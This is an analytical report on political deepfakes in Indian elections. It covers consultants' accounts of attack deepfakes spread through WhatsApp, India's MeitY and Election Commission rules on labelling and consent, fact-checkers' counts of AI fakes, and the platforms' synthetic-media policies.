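Consultants who spoke anonymously described a much less scrupulous business. Shortly before the state elections of late 2023, Outlook Business interviewed almost a dozen people for *Deepfake Elections*, at consultancies that together served all the major parties. One consultant, working on the Telangana campaign, said that campaigners made some deepfakes to promote their own candidate and others to spread misinformation about opponents. This consultant had released one against an opponent the week before, knew that the other side was doing the same, and said nobody would complain publicly "because everyone's hands are dirty". Consultants also told Al Jazeera that agencies made attack material and hid its origin.

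The material went out through WhatsApp groups. Campaigns created some groups and bought control of others, paying about 5,000 rupees ($60) for a rural group of 250 people. A second consultant said teams sorted the groups by how gullible their members were and preferred people aged 18 to 25. They sent these groups the worst fakes, which showed women politicians drinking or portrayed men as womanizers. The consultants chose WhatsApp because users of Instagram and X could report a suspicious post, and by the time a clip reached those sites, it had already had its intended effect.

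These admissions deserve more weight than a named founder's account of refusing jobs, because the consultants were describing their own misconduct and could not use the article to attract clients. They may still have exaggerated their sophistication. In these conversations, "deepfake" also covered morphed still images as well as synthetic video, so the article is better evidence of intent to deceive than of how many voice clones campaigns made.

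The reasons they gave for secrecy were mostly practical. They wanted to avoid takedowns, and they asked for anonymity because they feared trouble at work or harassment from parties. Their secrecy could also mean that the stigma was still strong, since people hide what they expect others to condemn, but that was not the main reason they gave. The remark about dirty hands points to a weakness in the norm. Condemnation requires an accuser, and the parties best placed to accuse their rivals did not want anyone to look at their own work.

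The use of intermediaries continued after 2023. The Caravan's *Inside the shadowy world of political content propagation*, published in December 2026, traces supposedly independent political content to consultancies, smaller firms and middlemen. The Ideaz Factory, which dubbed Tiwari in 2020, appears in the investigation, but that alone does not show that it made attack deepfakes.

### Did fear of condemnation hold makers back?

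Fewer deepfakes appeared in 2024 than many experts had expected. Mayank Vatsa, whose department at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur built a detection tool, told Rebelo that his team had prepared for 50,000 to 100,000 over three months but processed only 800 to 1,000. Daepp and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to social restraints. Jadoun's temporary withdrawal and the ElevenLabs fee fit that explanation.

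The politicians' requests fit this explanation much less well. If Jadoun's figures are even roughly right, many campaigns were willing to ask a stranger for malicious material. Fear of condemnation may have influenced well-known studios while having little effect on their clients.

Campaigns may also have lacked the technical means. Vatsa attributed this to a shortage of good speech models for Hindi and other Indian languages. Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, also cite technical difficulties, and add that conventional fakes were cheaper and more persuasive. Daepp and colleagues think technical barriers mattered less, because skilled makers could avoid a company's safeguards by running open-source models on their own computers. But avoiding safeguards does not improve the quality of a model's speech in languages such as Bhojpuri.

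As a rough test, if makers held back in 2024 because they feared condemnation, easier cloning should not have changed their behavior much. The study can't show whether it did, because its interviews ended in June 2024, before the tools of 2025 and 2026 existed. Waghre argues from what parties did next that they had lacked the capacity, not the will. In November 2024, on the eve of voting in Maharashtra, the BJP's official account posted audio clips that implicated a rival politician in a scam. Fact-checkers judged at least three of the clips to be AI-generated, and the party left them up. An official party account has a lot of reputation to lose and can't escape blame by changing its name, so this case counts against the view that reputation restrains parties, though it is only one case.

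### Did approved work equip the attackers?

More troublingly, approved commissions may have paid for the people and skills that campaigns then used against their opponents. The consultants who spoke to Outlook Business worked in a business that made both approved deepfakes and ones used against opponents. Skills clearly spread from suppliers to parties, too. The Janata Dal (United) team in Bihar told BOOM that consultants had given it some initial training and that it now did most of its AI work itself, though it made memes and cartoons. When Jadoun showed Shukla his two-way calling system, Jadoun called such systems "a hundred times more dangerous than deepfakes" and added that if his company could build one, anyone could.

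But the best-known studios learned their trade outside approved political work. Jadoun taught himself in 2020 by putting famous faces into parodies, and later made film stars look younger in advertisements. Nayagam came to politics through experiments related to the film industry. Attack deepfakes were also circulating by November 2023, around the time of Jadoun's first known political commission, so there was little time for approved work to have led to them.

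Cheap tools weaken the argument further. Jadoun told Rebelo that anyone could clone ten voices for less than $5, and that parties did not go to companies for unethical work because they could do it themselves. He has an interest in saying this, since it clears studios like his, and the consultants' testimony suggests that parties did hire outsiders for attacks. But free voice-cloning websites were already available, so a campaign that wanted to fake a rival's voice did not need a studio that had practiced on willing politicians.

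Approved work may have done more to make the technology respectable. Christopher told New Lines Magazine that satirical clones had created social acceptance for it in politics. But satire is often made without anyone's approval, so even if he is right, approved clones are only partly responsible for that acceptance.

Approved and malicious deepfakes probably overlap most in how they are distributed. The phone numbers and WhatsApp groups used to send a leader's festival greeting can also be used to send a fake of a rival. In Assam in 2026, BOOM's *The Reel Election* found a network that ran from official political pages to anonymous creators, with the same AI videos appearing on many accounts within hours. However, parties built much of this distribution network for ordinary campaigning and would have it even without approved cloning. To show that approved cloning itself supplied the attackers,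 someone would have to trace a malicious clip to a voice model or technician that a campaign had first used for approved work.

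## Official texts: what India's rules say about labels and consent

India has no rule specifically for authorized deepfakes. Since 2024, MeitY and the Election Commission have issued general instructions on synthetic media, most of which depend on whether a clip is labeled or is likely to deceive people. Only the Election Commission's October 2025 advisory makes the depicted person's consent part of the test for political impersonation.

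### MeitY's advisories of March 2024

On March 1, 2024, seven weeks before the general election began, MeitY told platforms to get its permission before releasing unreliable AI tools to the Indian public. Waghre traces this to a dispute over a text answer that Google's Gemini chatbot gave when asked whether Modi and other leaders were fascists. A junior IT minister had complained that the answer broke the IT Rules, but he did not explain how.

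Two weeks later, MeitY issued a replacement advisory that dropped the requirement to get its permission. The new advisory kept the advice that tools capable of making deepfakes should label their output or embed permanent metadata in it, whether or not the politician depicted had ordered the clone. Neither advisory required the consent of the person being cloned. Both were addressed to platforms rather than parties, so when Jadoun filmed Rathore the following month, neither required the campaign to label the result.

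### The Election Commission's three advisories

The Election Commission of India issued its first advisory on synthetic media on May 6, 2024, after two of the election's seven phases. It acted after the Delhi High Court asked it to consider a petition about deepfakes. In its press note, *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), the Commission told parties to refrain from "publishing and circulating deep fake audios/videos". They had to remove such material within three hours of learning of it and warn whoever in the party was responsible.

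Read literally, this rule banned Rathore's avatar along with every malicious clone. But the Commission did not define a deepfake, and in the same note it warned specifically about deepfakes that "distort information or propagate misinformation". A party could argue that a leader's approved message did neither, much as Vishnoi had argued that Tiwari's video was too harmless to be a deepfake. *Remove fake content within three hours, EC tells political parties* (2024), a Press Trust of India report published by LatestLY, adds that the Commission told parties not to impersonate "another person", which a politician who clones himself does not do.

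The three-hour deadline was also vague because the advisory, as Waghre points out, did not specify what counted as notifying a party or how to do it. And when a party deletes a video from its own page, the copies people have forwarded on WhatsApp remain.

The second advisory, on January 16, 2025, required parties to label anything "generated or significantly altered by AI technologies", according to The Pioneer's *EC issues advisory on use of AI in poll campaigning* (2025). Requiring a label implies that parties may use synthetic campaign material, so this was the first advisory to clearly accommodate authorized deepfakes. The requirement did not depend on consent, so a leader's own dubbed speech needed the same label as a fake of an opponent, although the earlier advisory still applied to the fake. Waghre notes that the Commission mentioned no violations by parties, even though the BJP had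 posted its Maharashtra audio clips only two months before.

The third advisory came out on October 24, 2025, less than two weeks before Bihar began voting. It is much more detailed:

- **Label.** Synthetic or AI-altered material must carry a notice such as "AI-Generated" over at least 10% of the visible display, or during the first 10% of an audio clip. In a video, the notice goes at the top of the screen.
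- **Maker's name.** The metadata or the caption must identify the entity that generated the material, according to The Morung Express' *ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated*.
- **Records.** Parties must keep internal records of all their AI-generated campaign material so that the Commission can check them.
- **Removal.** Parties must take down misleading material within three hours of notice, as Joy (2025), in *Contaminating level-playing field*, reported.

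On a phone held upright, the label would fill a strip as wide as the screen and a tenth of its height. A one-minute call in a cloned voice would need a six-second announcement. The formula does not work for two-way calls, because nobody knows at the start how long the conversation will last.

The maker's name is of limited use to voters. Voters who saw a caption crediting Jadoun's studio would have learned who generated Rathore's avatar, but not whether Rathore had agreed to it. The campaign could also put the name in the metadata, where few voters would look. The internal records may be better evidence of what a party approved, but the party compiles them itself and can leave out anything it doesn't want to admit.

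The advisory also has a consent clause, which summaries report differently. Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI generated content in political campaigns* (2025) reports that the clause forbids synthetic content that misrepresents a person's identity, appearance or voice "without consent in a way that misleads voters". Waghre describes a ban on using a person's identity, voice or likeness without consent, whether or not anyone is misled. The difference matters for satire such as the Congress clip that put Modi's face on the singer of "Chor", since Modi presumably had not agreed to it but it was unlikely to fool anyone. Business Today's version is more specific and probably closer to the official wording.

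Under that version, an approved clone can never break the clause, however badly it misleads voters. Bhati thought he was talking to Rathore, but Rathore had consented, so Bhati's only protection would be the label. The clause also does not settle who can consent for the dead, although TVK had released an AI endorsement by the late Annadurai only about five weeks earlier.

The Commission's reasons for the advisory were broader than the clause. LatestLY's *ECI issues advisory to control misuse of AI generated content during elections* (2025) quotes the Commission's concern about realistic synthetic material "depicting political leaders making electorally sensitive messages", which the Commission said was contaminating the level playing field. This description covers authorized deepfakes as well as malicious ones. A party with more money for cloning gains an advantage from its leaders' synthetic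 speeches even if they have all consented.

### What the 2026 amendment covers

MeitY notified its amendment to the IT Rules on February 10, 2026, and it took effect ten days later. The Election Commission's advisories instruct parties, while the IT Rules apply to intermediaries, companies that store or carry other people's content. An intermediary that breaks the rules risks losing its legal immunity for what its users post.

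The amendment applies to "synthetically generated information". Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), a law firm's commentary, quotes the definition, which has four conditions:

1. The material is audio, visual or both. Text alone does not count.
2. Someone has "artificially or algorithmically" created or altered it using a computer.
3. It "appears to be real, authentic or true".
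4. It depicts a person or event in a way that people are likely to perceive as "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event".

The definition does not depend on consent, so Rathore's avatar and a malicious clone of him would both qualify, though the singing monkey that Congress used in Bihar would not. The definition covers "any individual" without requiring that the person be alive, so there is a good case that it includes Karunanidhi's speech to his son.

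Another law firm's summary, JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), lists three exclusions. The first covers routine or good-faith editing, such as color correction and noise reduction, that does not materially change the meaning. The second covers preparing documents, teaching materials, research and illustrative content in good faith, as long as this does not produce a false document or record. The third covers using computers "solely to improve" things like accessibility, clarity or translation, without generating or manipulating any material part of the content.

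The translation exclusion matters most to Indian campaigns because they often describe dubbing as translation. MeitY's FAQ, which an unofficial website reproduces as *IT Act & Rules* (2026), excludes translations and subtitles from the definition but includes voice cloning. A speech dubbed into another language in a cloned voice fits both the excluded and the included categories.

A translated video probably falls inside the definition if the studio replaces the whole soundtrack and redraws the speaker's mouth, since both seem to be material parts of a video of someone speaking. Keeping the meaning unchanged does not exempt it, because that test applies to routine editing, not translation. Subtitles are clearly exempt because they leave the picture and sound alone. Modi's live translation in Varanasi would also be safe if the Tamil voice in people's earphones did not imitate his own. MeitY's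 answers are not legally binding, so a court could draw the line elsewhere.

### Labels, provenance and the abandoned 10% rule

If material meets the definition and is not otherwise illegal, intermediaries that help users make or share it must label it prominently. Audio needs a spoken disclosure at the start. Where technically feasible, the file must also carry permanent metadata or a similar marker, including a unique identifier for the computer resource that made or changed it. Intermediaries may not let users remove the label or the marker.

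According to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026), platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answers, and label any material they confirm is synthetic.

None of this provenance data records consent. An identifier might lead investigators to the program that produced a fake of a politician and help them find its maker. But if the politician's own campaign had used the same program, the approved clip would carry the same kind of identifier.

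MeitY's October 2025 draft, the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), was mainly about disclosure. The ministry changed much of it after consultation.

| | Draft of October 2025 | Final rules of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Any kind of information, including text | Audio and visual material only |
| Good-faith exclusions | None | Editing, documents and teaching materials, accessibility and translation |
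| Size of label | At least 10% of the display, or the first 10% of the audio | No fixed size, but the label must be prominent |
| Intermediaries covered | Those whose tools create or alter synthetic material | Also those that only publish or transmit it |
| Removal after an official order | Left at 36 hours | 3 hours |

The 10% rule remained in the Election Commission's advisory, which was issued two days after MeitY published its draft and used similar wording. Deccan Chronicle's *Conditions For AI Generated Content For Polls* reports that the Commission applied the same figure to the 2026 Tamil Nadu election. A small but noticeable label could therefore comply with the IT Rules but break the Commission's.

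In April 2026 MeitY proposed tightening its standard again by requiring labels to stay visible for the entire duration of the content, according to Indian Infrastructure's *MeitY proposes stricter disclosure rules for AI generated content* (2026). This would stop a campaign from labeling only the first second of an avatar's video. It would also help people who start watching halfway through.

### The ban on deceptive impersonation

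The amendment bans some synthetic material and requires platforms to use technical measures to keep it from being made or shared. The banned categories include sexual abuse material, nonconsensual intimate images, forged documents and material about obtaining weapons. The amendment also bans material that falsely depicts a person by misrepresenting their identity, voice, conduct or statements "in a manner likely to deceive".

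This last category does not mention consent either. On a strict reading, it covers an approved clone that deceives its listeners. Rathore's call gave Bhati the false impression that Rathore was on the phone. On a lenient reading, the call did not falsely depict Rathore, because he had commissioned the message and stood by it. MeitY's description of the category, deepfakes of people "making statements they never made", does not settle which reading is right, because a politician who approves a synthetic speech has adopted the statement without saying it aloud.

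The strict reading fits the wording better, and it resembles Norton's argument that impersonation harms listeners as well as the person impersonated. But the lenient reading would probably prevail in practice because of how complaints work. According to MeitY's answers, platforms now have two hours instead of 24 to act on certain urgent complaints, including those about impersonation. Under the rules, only the person depicted or someone acting on their behalf can use this route. A politician who ordered a clone has no reason to complain about it, so the complaint process treats approved and unapproved clips differently even though the ban does not.

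Voters have a slower route, which is to complain to the platform. Since 2021 the IT Rules have required platforms to tell users not to post anything that misleads the recipient about the origin of a message, and an undisclosed clone fits that description well. The amendment gives platforms 36 hours to deal with a request to remove such material, down from 72. But voters can complain only once they realize that the voice is synthetic, and Bhati didn't realize that it was.

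The better-known cut in the deadline, from 36 hours to three, applies when a platform receives a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorized government officer. The Election Commission's three-hour limit applies to political parties, and it starts when somebody brings the material to the party's attention, whether or not any authority has ruled on it.

### One dubbed speech under both sets of rules

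Suppose a candidate records a one-minute speech in Hindi and approves a Tamil version with a cloned voice and altered lip movements. A week before the vote, the party posts the Tamil version on Instagram without a label. The table compares this clip with a fake video of a rival confessing, and treats any labeled clip as also meeting the requirements to name its maker and keep records.

| Clip | Election Commission advisory, October 2025 | IT Rules, February 2026 |
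|---|---|---|
| Candidate's own dubbed speech, unlabeled | Breaks the label rule but not the consent clause | Lacks the required label, and is illegal if it counts as deceptive impersonation |
| The same speech, labeled | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rival's fake confession, unlabeled | Breaks the label rule and the consent clause | Illegal if likely to deceive |
| The same confession, labeled | Breaks the consent clause if it still misleads voters | Allowed only if it is unlikely to deceive and breaks no other law |

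The candidate's consent does not excuse the missing label under either set of rules. The Election Commission requires the party to put a notice across the top of the video and name the studio. What happens after a complaint is less clear. The Morung Express reports that any content violating the advisory must be removed, but Joy connects the three-hour deadline with misleading content. If the Tamil version is accurate, the party could argue that it only needs to add a label. The advisory sets no fixed penalty in either case.

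The IT Rules require more of Instagram than of the candidate. Instagram has to ask whether the video is synthetic, check the answer and add the label. If the party answers falsely and Instagram's software fails to detect it, Instagram should keep its immunity if its checks were reasonable. It would lose that immunity if it knowingly left the video unlabeled. Nishith Desai Associates note that the amendment does not define how much a platform must know, or make clear whether a platform could lose its immunity for innocently failing to detect a clip.

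The party might also send the same file to thousands of WhatsApp groups. Nishith Desai Associates think the amendment may apply to messaging services, since it covers companies that only transmit synthetic material. But WhatsApp encrypts messages so that it cannot read them in transit, and it has no practical way to inspect and label each video. The party's own duty to label is therefore much more important on WhatsApp.

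If the rival's fake confession carries a label, its maker can argue that nobody was likely to be deceived, even though the rival never agreed to appear. For de Ruiter, the wrong lies in portraying people in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed, so on that view the label would not remove it.

Viewers and fact-checkers also can't tell from an "AI-Generated" label whether a clip is authorized. Neither set of rules requires anyone to state publicly who approved the clip, though the parties' internal records could provide that information.

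### Breadth

Critics of the October draft argued that it would cover much harmless work. The human rights group WITNESS (2025) warned that journalists, artists and civil society groups used AI for editing, captions and translation, and that the draft could require the 10% label on all of this work. It also feared that platforms would remove legitimate material as a precaution.

MeitY's final rules resolve much of this. They exclude ordinary editing and subtitles, do not cover text, and drop the fixed label size. The remaining problem is satire. Nishith Desai Associates think obvious parody may fall outside the definition, but find it hard to say when satire or a reenactment becomes indistinguishable from reality, because viewers differ. The "Chor" clip used a clone of Modi's voice, and someone who only heard it might have judged it differently from someone who saw his face on a singer's body.

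The law firm also expects cautious platforms to label so much that users stop paying attention to labels. This would weaken the argument that voters learn from labeled clones to check where a clip came from. If a retouched holiday photograph carries the same notice as a politician's synthetic speech, the notice gives voters little reason to check either. The exclusion for routine editing reduces this risk, but only if platforms can reliably tell editing from synthesis.

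### Censorship

The shorter deadline may lead platforms to comply with orders before examining them. Three hours is little time to decide whether a political video is deceptive, especially if the order arrives at night or the video is in a language that few of the company's staff speak. Waghre also reports concerns that vague standards encourage platforms to remove material before anyone orders them to.

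Supporters of a short deadline can point to the BJP's Maharashtra clips, which went up at around 11 p.m. on the eve of voting. Even if the platform had received an order immediately, a 36-hour deadline would have allowed it to leave the clips up until about 11 a.m. on the day after the vote. A three-hour deadline would have expired at around 2 a.m., before the polls opened. MeitY also requires a court order or a written notice with reasons from a senior officer, so a politician cannot trigger the deadline just by complaining to the platform.

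This answers the complaint about speed well, but not the worry about who issues the orders. The Maharashtra clips came from the party that led the national government, and officials might have been slow to order their removal. Waghre gives another example from the 2024 campaign, when police in Kolkata threatened people who had shared a synthetic video of West Bengal's then chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, dancing. Modi responded by praising a similar video of himself. The police acted under the older rules, so the amendment did not create selective enforcement, but it gives whoever is in power a faster way to do it.

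Courts provide some check on this power. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an earlier amendment to the IT Rules that let a government unit identify false statements about the government's own business. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a survey of misinformation laws by Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), cites the rejection of truth-determination measures in India as an example of rules that worked differently in practice than on paper. But a ruling that takes months comes too late for a legitimate campaign video removed two days before an election.

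### The legal force of an advisory

The Election Commission calls its instructions advisories, and parties may treat them as advice. Waghre found no public evidence that the Commission acted against the BJP over the Maharashtra clips, which were still on the party's official account more than a year later. The Model Code of Conduct has the same weakness because most of it is not statute.

The Commission's legal position is stronger than this record suggests. It based the October advisory on Article 324 of the Constitution, which gives it control over the conduct of elections. In December 1977 the Supreme Court held that this article lets the Commission act on matters that legislation does not cover. The Commission used this power in 2019 to bar several prominent politicians from campaigning for two or three days because of their speeches. A 1968 order on party symbols also lets it suspend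 a party's official recognition for defying its lawful directions.

So the Commission could probably punish a party that repeatedly ignored the labeling rules. But a suspension would be far too harsh for one unlabeled dub, and the advisory provides no smaller penalty, such as a fine for each clip. Waghre's criticism that the Commission seems unwilling to act is therefore more persuasive than the claim that it lacks the power to.

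MeitY's advisories are weak for a different reason: the ministry can explain the IT Rules in a letter but probably cannot add new duties that way. In March 2026 it invited comments on draft amendments meant to strengthen platforms' compliance with its clarifications, advisories and directions (*Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders*, 2026). This suggests it was not confident that platforms were already bound to comply. Giving advisories more force would make the 2024 labeling advice harder to ignore, but it would also let officials impose duties like that year's permission requirement with less scrutiny.

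### Whether AI tools are intermediaries

The IT Rules can impose duties only on intermediaries, and Waghre notes that companies offering generative AI may not qualify. The Information Technology Act of 2000 defines an intermediary as one who receives, stores or transmits electronic records for someone else, or provides a service relating to those records. A video-sharing site clearly fits this definition, but a program that generates a new sentence in Modi's voice looks more like an author. If it is one, it may have no immunity for other people's content, so threatening to remove that immunity would have little effect.

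MeitY can reply that the user supplies the script and the recordings, and that the company only provides a service that turns them into a clip. This is fairly convincing for a dubbing website that follows a campaign's script, but less so for a two-way clone whose language model composes the answers. The final rules cover platforms that distribute synthetic material as well as those that make it, so Instagram would still have to label a voice generator's output even if a court held that the generator was not an intermediary.

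But that doesn't help when a deepfake is made and distributed without online tools or social media. Jadoun built Rathore's clone from open-source software and sent it out partly by telephone, so no online tool had to mark the file and no social media company could check the calls. Only an obligation on the campaign would reliably cover such calls, and that obligation comes from the Election Commission's advisories.

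### The delayed consultation paper

In the second half of 2026, the central government was considering a dedicated AI law. In July S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said India might need one as the risks changed (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). Later that month, Vision IAS's *Centre weighs curbs on AI autonomy, consent rules for deepfakes* (2026), a news summary for civil service candidates, described MeitY as considering a consent-based framework. By August the government was preparing to start drafting, but IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) reported that the instrument's form and scope were still undecided.

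On October 8 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised a consultation paper within a month. He said deepfakes would be a major focus and called them a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" (*AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*, The New Indian Express, 2026). He worried that people increasingly could not tell deepfakes from genuine material and were believing false things as a result. He also said that laws alone could not regulate AI and that the technology industry had to take primary responsibility.

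The consultation paper had not appeared by December 6, about four weeks after the promised date. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that the ministry attributed the delay to advances in AI models, amid international concern about AI and encryption. So there is no official proposal on deepfakes to assess yet, only Vaishnaw's remarks and the July report about consent.

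A consent rule could give politicians and film stars grounds to complain about a labeled fake that deceived nobody, which the current rules mostly do not. But Vaishnaw said he worried that people believe what they see, and a rule based only on the consent of the person depicted would not address this. To address both problems, a law would need to require consent from the person depicted and disclosure to the audience. It would also have to decide who may consent for the dead, and whether an open-ended permission like Bhagat's is enough.

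### Rules in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan

Other countries' rules protect different people. Abbas and colleagues count 71 new laws and policies on misinformation and related harms worldwide in 2025, up from 11 in 2016, and find that newer measures increasingly target specific harms such as deepfakes. In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in unsolicited calls by ruling that they count as artificial voices under an existing law on automated calls. A campaign that uses such a voice in calls to mobile phones generally needs the prior consent of the person called, even if the speaker has agreed. South Korea forbids realistic AI-generated audio, images and video in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labeled or the candidate has approved them. This avoids disputes over consent, but it would also have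 stopped an accurate Tamil dub of a Hindi speech. Taiwan's election law is narrower. People who use deepfakes of candidates to spread falsehoods that could cause harm, intending to affect the result, face up to seven years in prison. A fake confession by a rival could be a crime there even if it carried a label, but an accurate dub that the candidate had approved would normally be legal.

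## Counts and audits: how much circulated, how much was labelled, what platforms removed

Nobody has a reliable count of India's political deepfakes. The best-known figures come from fact-checkers, who count the claims they have debunked. Approved clones rarely appear in these totals, because a politician's dubbed speech doesn't usually misrepresent what that politician thinks. The totals are more useful for judging how common malicious impersonation was and whether it grew as approved cloning spread.

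### Fact-checks during the 2024 election

AI accounted for few of the falsehoods that fact-checkers found in 2024. In *2024 Elections Report*, Jacob (2024) analyzed 258 election fact-checks that BOOM published in English, Hindi and Bangla between March 1 and May 31. Twelve (4.7%) involved AI: nine voice clones and three deepfakes. By comparison, 111 involved old or unrelated footage and 53 involved cropped or morphed images and videos.

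Other fact-checkers had similar results. Alt News' *Year in Review* counts only seven AI-generated images or videos that the site thought worth checking in all of 2024, while its *2024 the year when misinformation shaped elections* counts 42 election fact-checks between April and June alone. Logically Facts (2024) debunked 224 claims between February 1 and June 4 and found that simple edits and old footage were still the most common methods.

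The largest set of fact-checks came from Project Shakti, a Google-backed collaboration that distributed over 6,000 debunks, according to The Quint's *Fact-Checking Election Misinformation & the ‘Shakti’ of Collaboration*. Gupta and Mathews report that only 2% of the stories the project reviewed involved deepfakes or other AI content. That would be about 120 of the 6,000, though several newsrooms may have debunked the same clip. BOOM and The Quint both contributed to the project, so its figure does not independently confirm theirs.

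The Deepfakes Analysis Unit provides better evidence that AI fakes were scarce. In March 2024, it opened a WhatsApp tipline for audio and video that people suspected was AI-generated. Pamposh Raina, who runs the unit, said that even most of these submissions had been manipulated by simple methods rather than AI, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*.

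The unit does not call everything made with AI a deepfake, because some of it is harmless and the person shown may have consented (Raina, 2024, *Year of elections*). If a voter had forwarded Rathore's avatar to the tipline, the unit could have classed it as "AI-generated" and left it out of its deepfake count.

Pratik Sinha of Alt News told Thomson Reuters Foundation that people realize a resurrected leader is propaganda but are more likely to believe a real video with a false caption, which is a practical reason to worry less about approved material. He is probably right about most viewers, though a housekeeper in Chennai took Karunanidhi's AI speech for an old recording.

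One count, by the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), included approved uses. Its analysis of 1,536 news articles from the first half of 2024 identified 62 separate AI-related cases in India's election, both helpful and harmful. But this measures what newspapers chose to cover. A campaign that placed millions of voice-cloned calls could count as one case, the same as a single fake video.

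### WhatsApp messages that volunteers donated

Fact-checkers see mostly public posts, while much of the campaign took place on WhatsApp. So for *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella asked roughly 400 people in rural India to donate messages from their groups. The sample covered more than 1,000 groups and over a million pieces of content. Garimella examined by hand about 2,000 items that WhatsApp had tagged "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023.

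Fewer than a dozen (under 0.6%) were recognizably AI-generated. They included pictures of an imaginary railway station that people passed off as a real one in Ayodhya, and a lip-synced video of a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims. None of the examples Garimella describes is a clone of an Indian politician's voice.

A related study by Garimella and the political scientist Simon Chauchard had a similar result. Gupta and Mathews report that it covered 500 mobile internet users in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, and 1,858 viral messages, of which 1%, or about 19, contained AI-generated content. Neither sample was representative of India, and the first ended before the general election campaign began.

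Garimella reasoned that anything widely shared should turn up among the messages WhatsApp tags as "forwarded many times." This makes sense for malicious fakes that strangers pass along, but not for most approved clones. WhatsApp applies the tag only after a message has traveled at least five hops from its original sender, and people have no reason to forward a video that greets one voter by name that far. A party can also post a leader's dubbed speech directly in thousands of groups, as the BJP did with Tiwari's, and reach a large audience in a single hop.

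The tagged messages are also a tiny part of the traffic. For *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, Nemani and Garimella collected over 5.5 million messages from 3,127 people in Uttar Pradesh between April and September 2024, and only about 1% carried the tag. They analyzed all the tagged messages and a random 5% of the rest, and found that images and videos made up more than half of this set. They did not estimate how much of the set was AI-generated. Their categories were text, images and video, so a cloned voice sent as an audio file would not have appeared in their results.

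These studies are good evidence that AI fakes were not flooding Indian WhatsApp groups in 2023 and 2024, but they provide almost no information about how many authorized clones voters received.

### Growth in 2025 and 2026

Fact-checkers found far more AI fakes after the general election. *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) counts 97 AI-related fact-checks in 2023, 108 in 2024 and 219 in 2025. Their share of all BOOM fact-checks rose from 8.35% in 2024 to 20.5% in 2025, partly because BOOM published fewer overall. Alt News's count of AI items rose from seven to 39, and in ten of those cases parties, politicians or news media had spread the item as real.

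Most of the new material had little to do with Indian campaigns, although this is the pattern one would expect if approved cloning had weakened the norm against impersonation. BOOM classed 78 of its 219 items as "AI slop", such as film stars at a religious festival they never attended and tigers attacking people. Another 22 targeted military leaders, mostly with false admissions about India's conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. It is hard to see how a party's approved dubs could have caused either kind, which together make up 100 of the 219 items.

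Nine of BOOM's 77 fact-checks about the 2025 Bihar election (11.7%) concerned deepfakes of political leaders, compared with 4.7% for all AI content in the 2024 general election. The increase is probably real, but nine is a small number, and better tools could explain it as easily as a weaker norm.

Alt News also found people calling real footage fake, either by mistake or on purpose. When an old clip of Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser, went viral in 2025, he dismissed it as a deepfake, but the site traced it to a lecture he had given in 2014. A count of fakes leaves out cases like this, which make up the liar's dividend.

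Rizwan collected examples from the 2026 state elections for BOOM but gave no total, so the series has no figure for that year. BOOM found AI-generated images of Modi that purported to show a camera crew staging his campaign appearances in Assam and Kerala. It also debunked many older forms of deception, including a video of security forces in Bangladesh that people claimed was from West Bengal.

The most detailed count from 2026 covers only Assam. The Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy (DAHRD), a Dutch group, examined over 2,400 posts on Facebook, Instagram and X between November 2025 and early April 2026. BOOM reports that the group judged 432 of them, about 18%, likely to be AI-generated. Thirty-one were deepfakes of Gaurav Gogoi, the state's Congress leader, including one that shows him reciting Pakistan's national anthem.

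Another DAHRD count, reported by The Quint, found just over 150 AI-generated posts among 8,635, or less than 2%, so the 18% does not mean that AI made up nearly a fifth of political posts in Assam. The two counts' view totals differ even more, at 45.4 million and nearly 1.4 million. According to Scroll's *Ahead of Assam polls, AI-generated disinformation targeted Muslims, state Congress chief*, a single Instagram account, Politooons, drew 40.2 million of the 45.4 million views. Including or excluding one account like that changes the view total more than any plausible error in judging which posts were AI-generated.

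### What platforms ask of uploaders

The main platforms adopted rules for synthetic media around the time of the 2024 election. Most of these rules depend on whether a clip is realistic or deceptive. Whether the person depicted approved matters mainly when someone makes a clone or complains about one.

| Company | Rule adopted by the end of 2024 | Does the depicted person's approval matter? |
|---|---|---|
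| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | Political advertisers had to disclose realistic synthetic images, video or audio of real people saying or doing things they had not. Ordinary users had to disclose realistic synthetic video and audio. | No |
| Google | Election advertisers had to disclose synthetic content that gave a false picture of real people or events. | No |
| YouTube | Uploaders had to disclose realistic synthetic content. People could ask YouTube to remove clips that simulated their face or voice. | Not for disclosure, but usually for removal |
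| X | Users could not post manipulated media that was likely to deceive people and cause harm. | Not directly |
| WhatsApp | Users could not impersonate others. They could pass on a message tagged "forwarded many times" to only one chat at a time. | Only in deciding what counts as impersonation |
| ElevenLabs | Users had to have permission to clone a voice. | Yes |

Meta's and Google's rules would have required the same disclosure from a campaign that advertised with Rathore's avatar as from one that advertised with a fake of his rival. India's own labeling rules also treat the two cases alike.

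YouTube's removal process and the urgent complaints route under the IT Rules both separate authorized clones from unauthorized ones, because politicians do not complain about clones they ordered. A complaint to YouTube does not guarantee removal, since YouTube also considers other factors, including whether a clip is satire and whether it shows a public figure endorsing a candidate.

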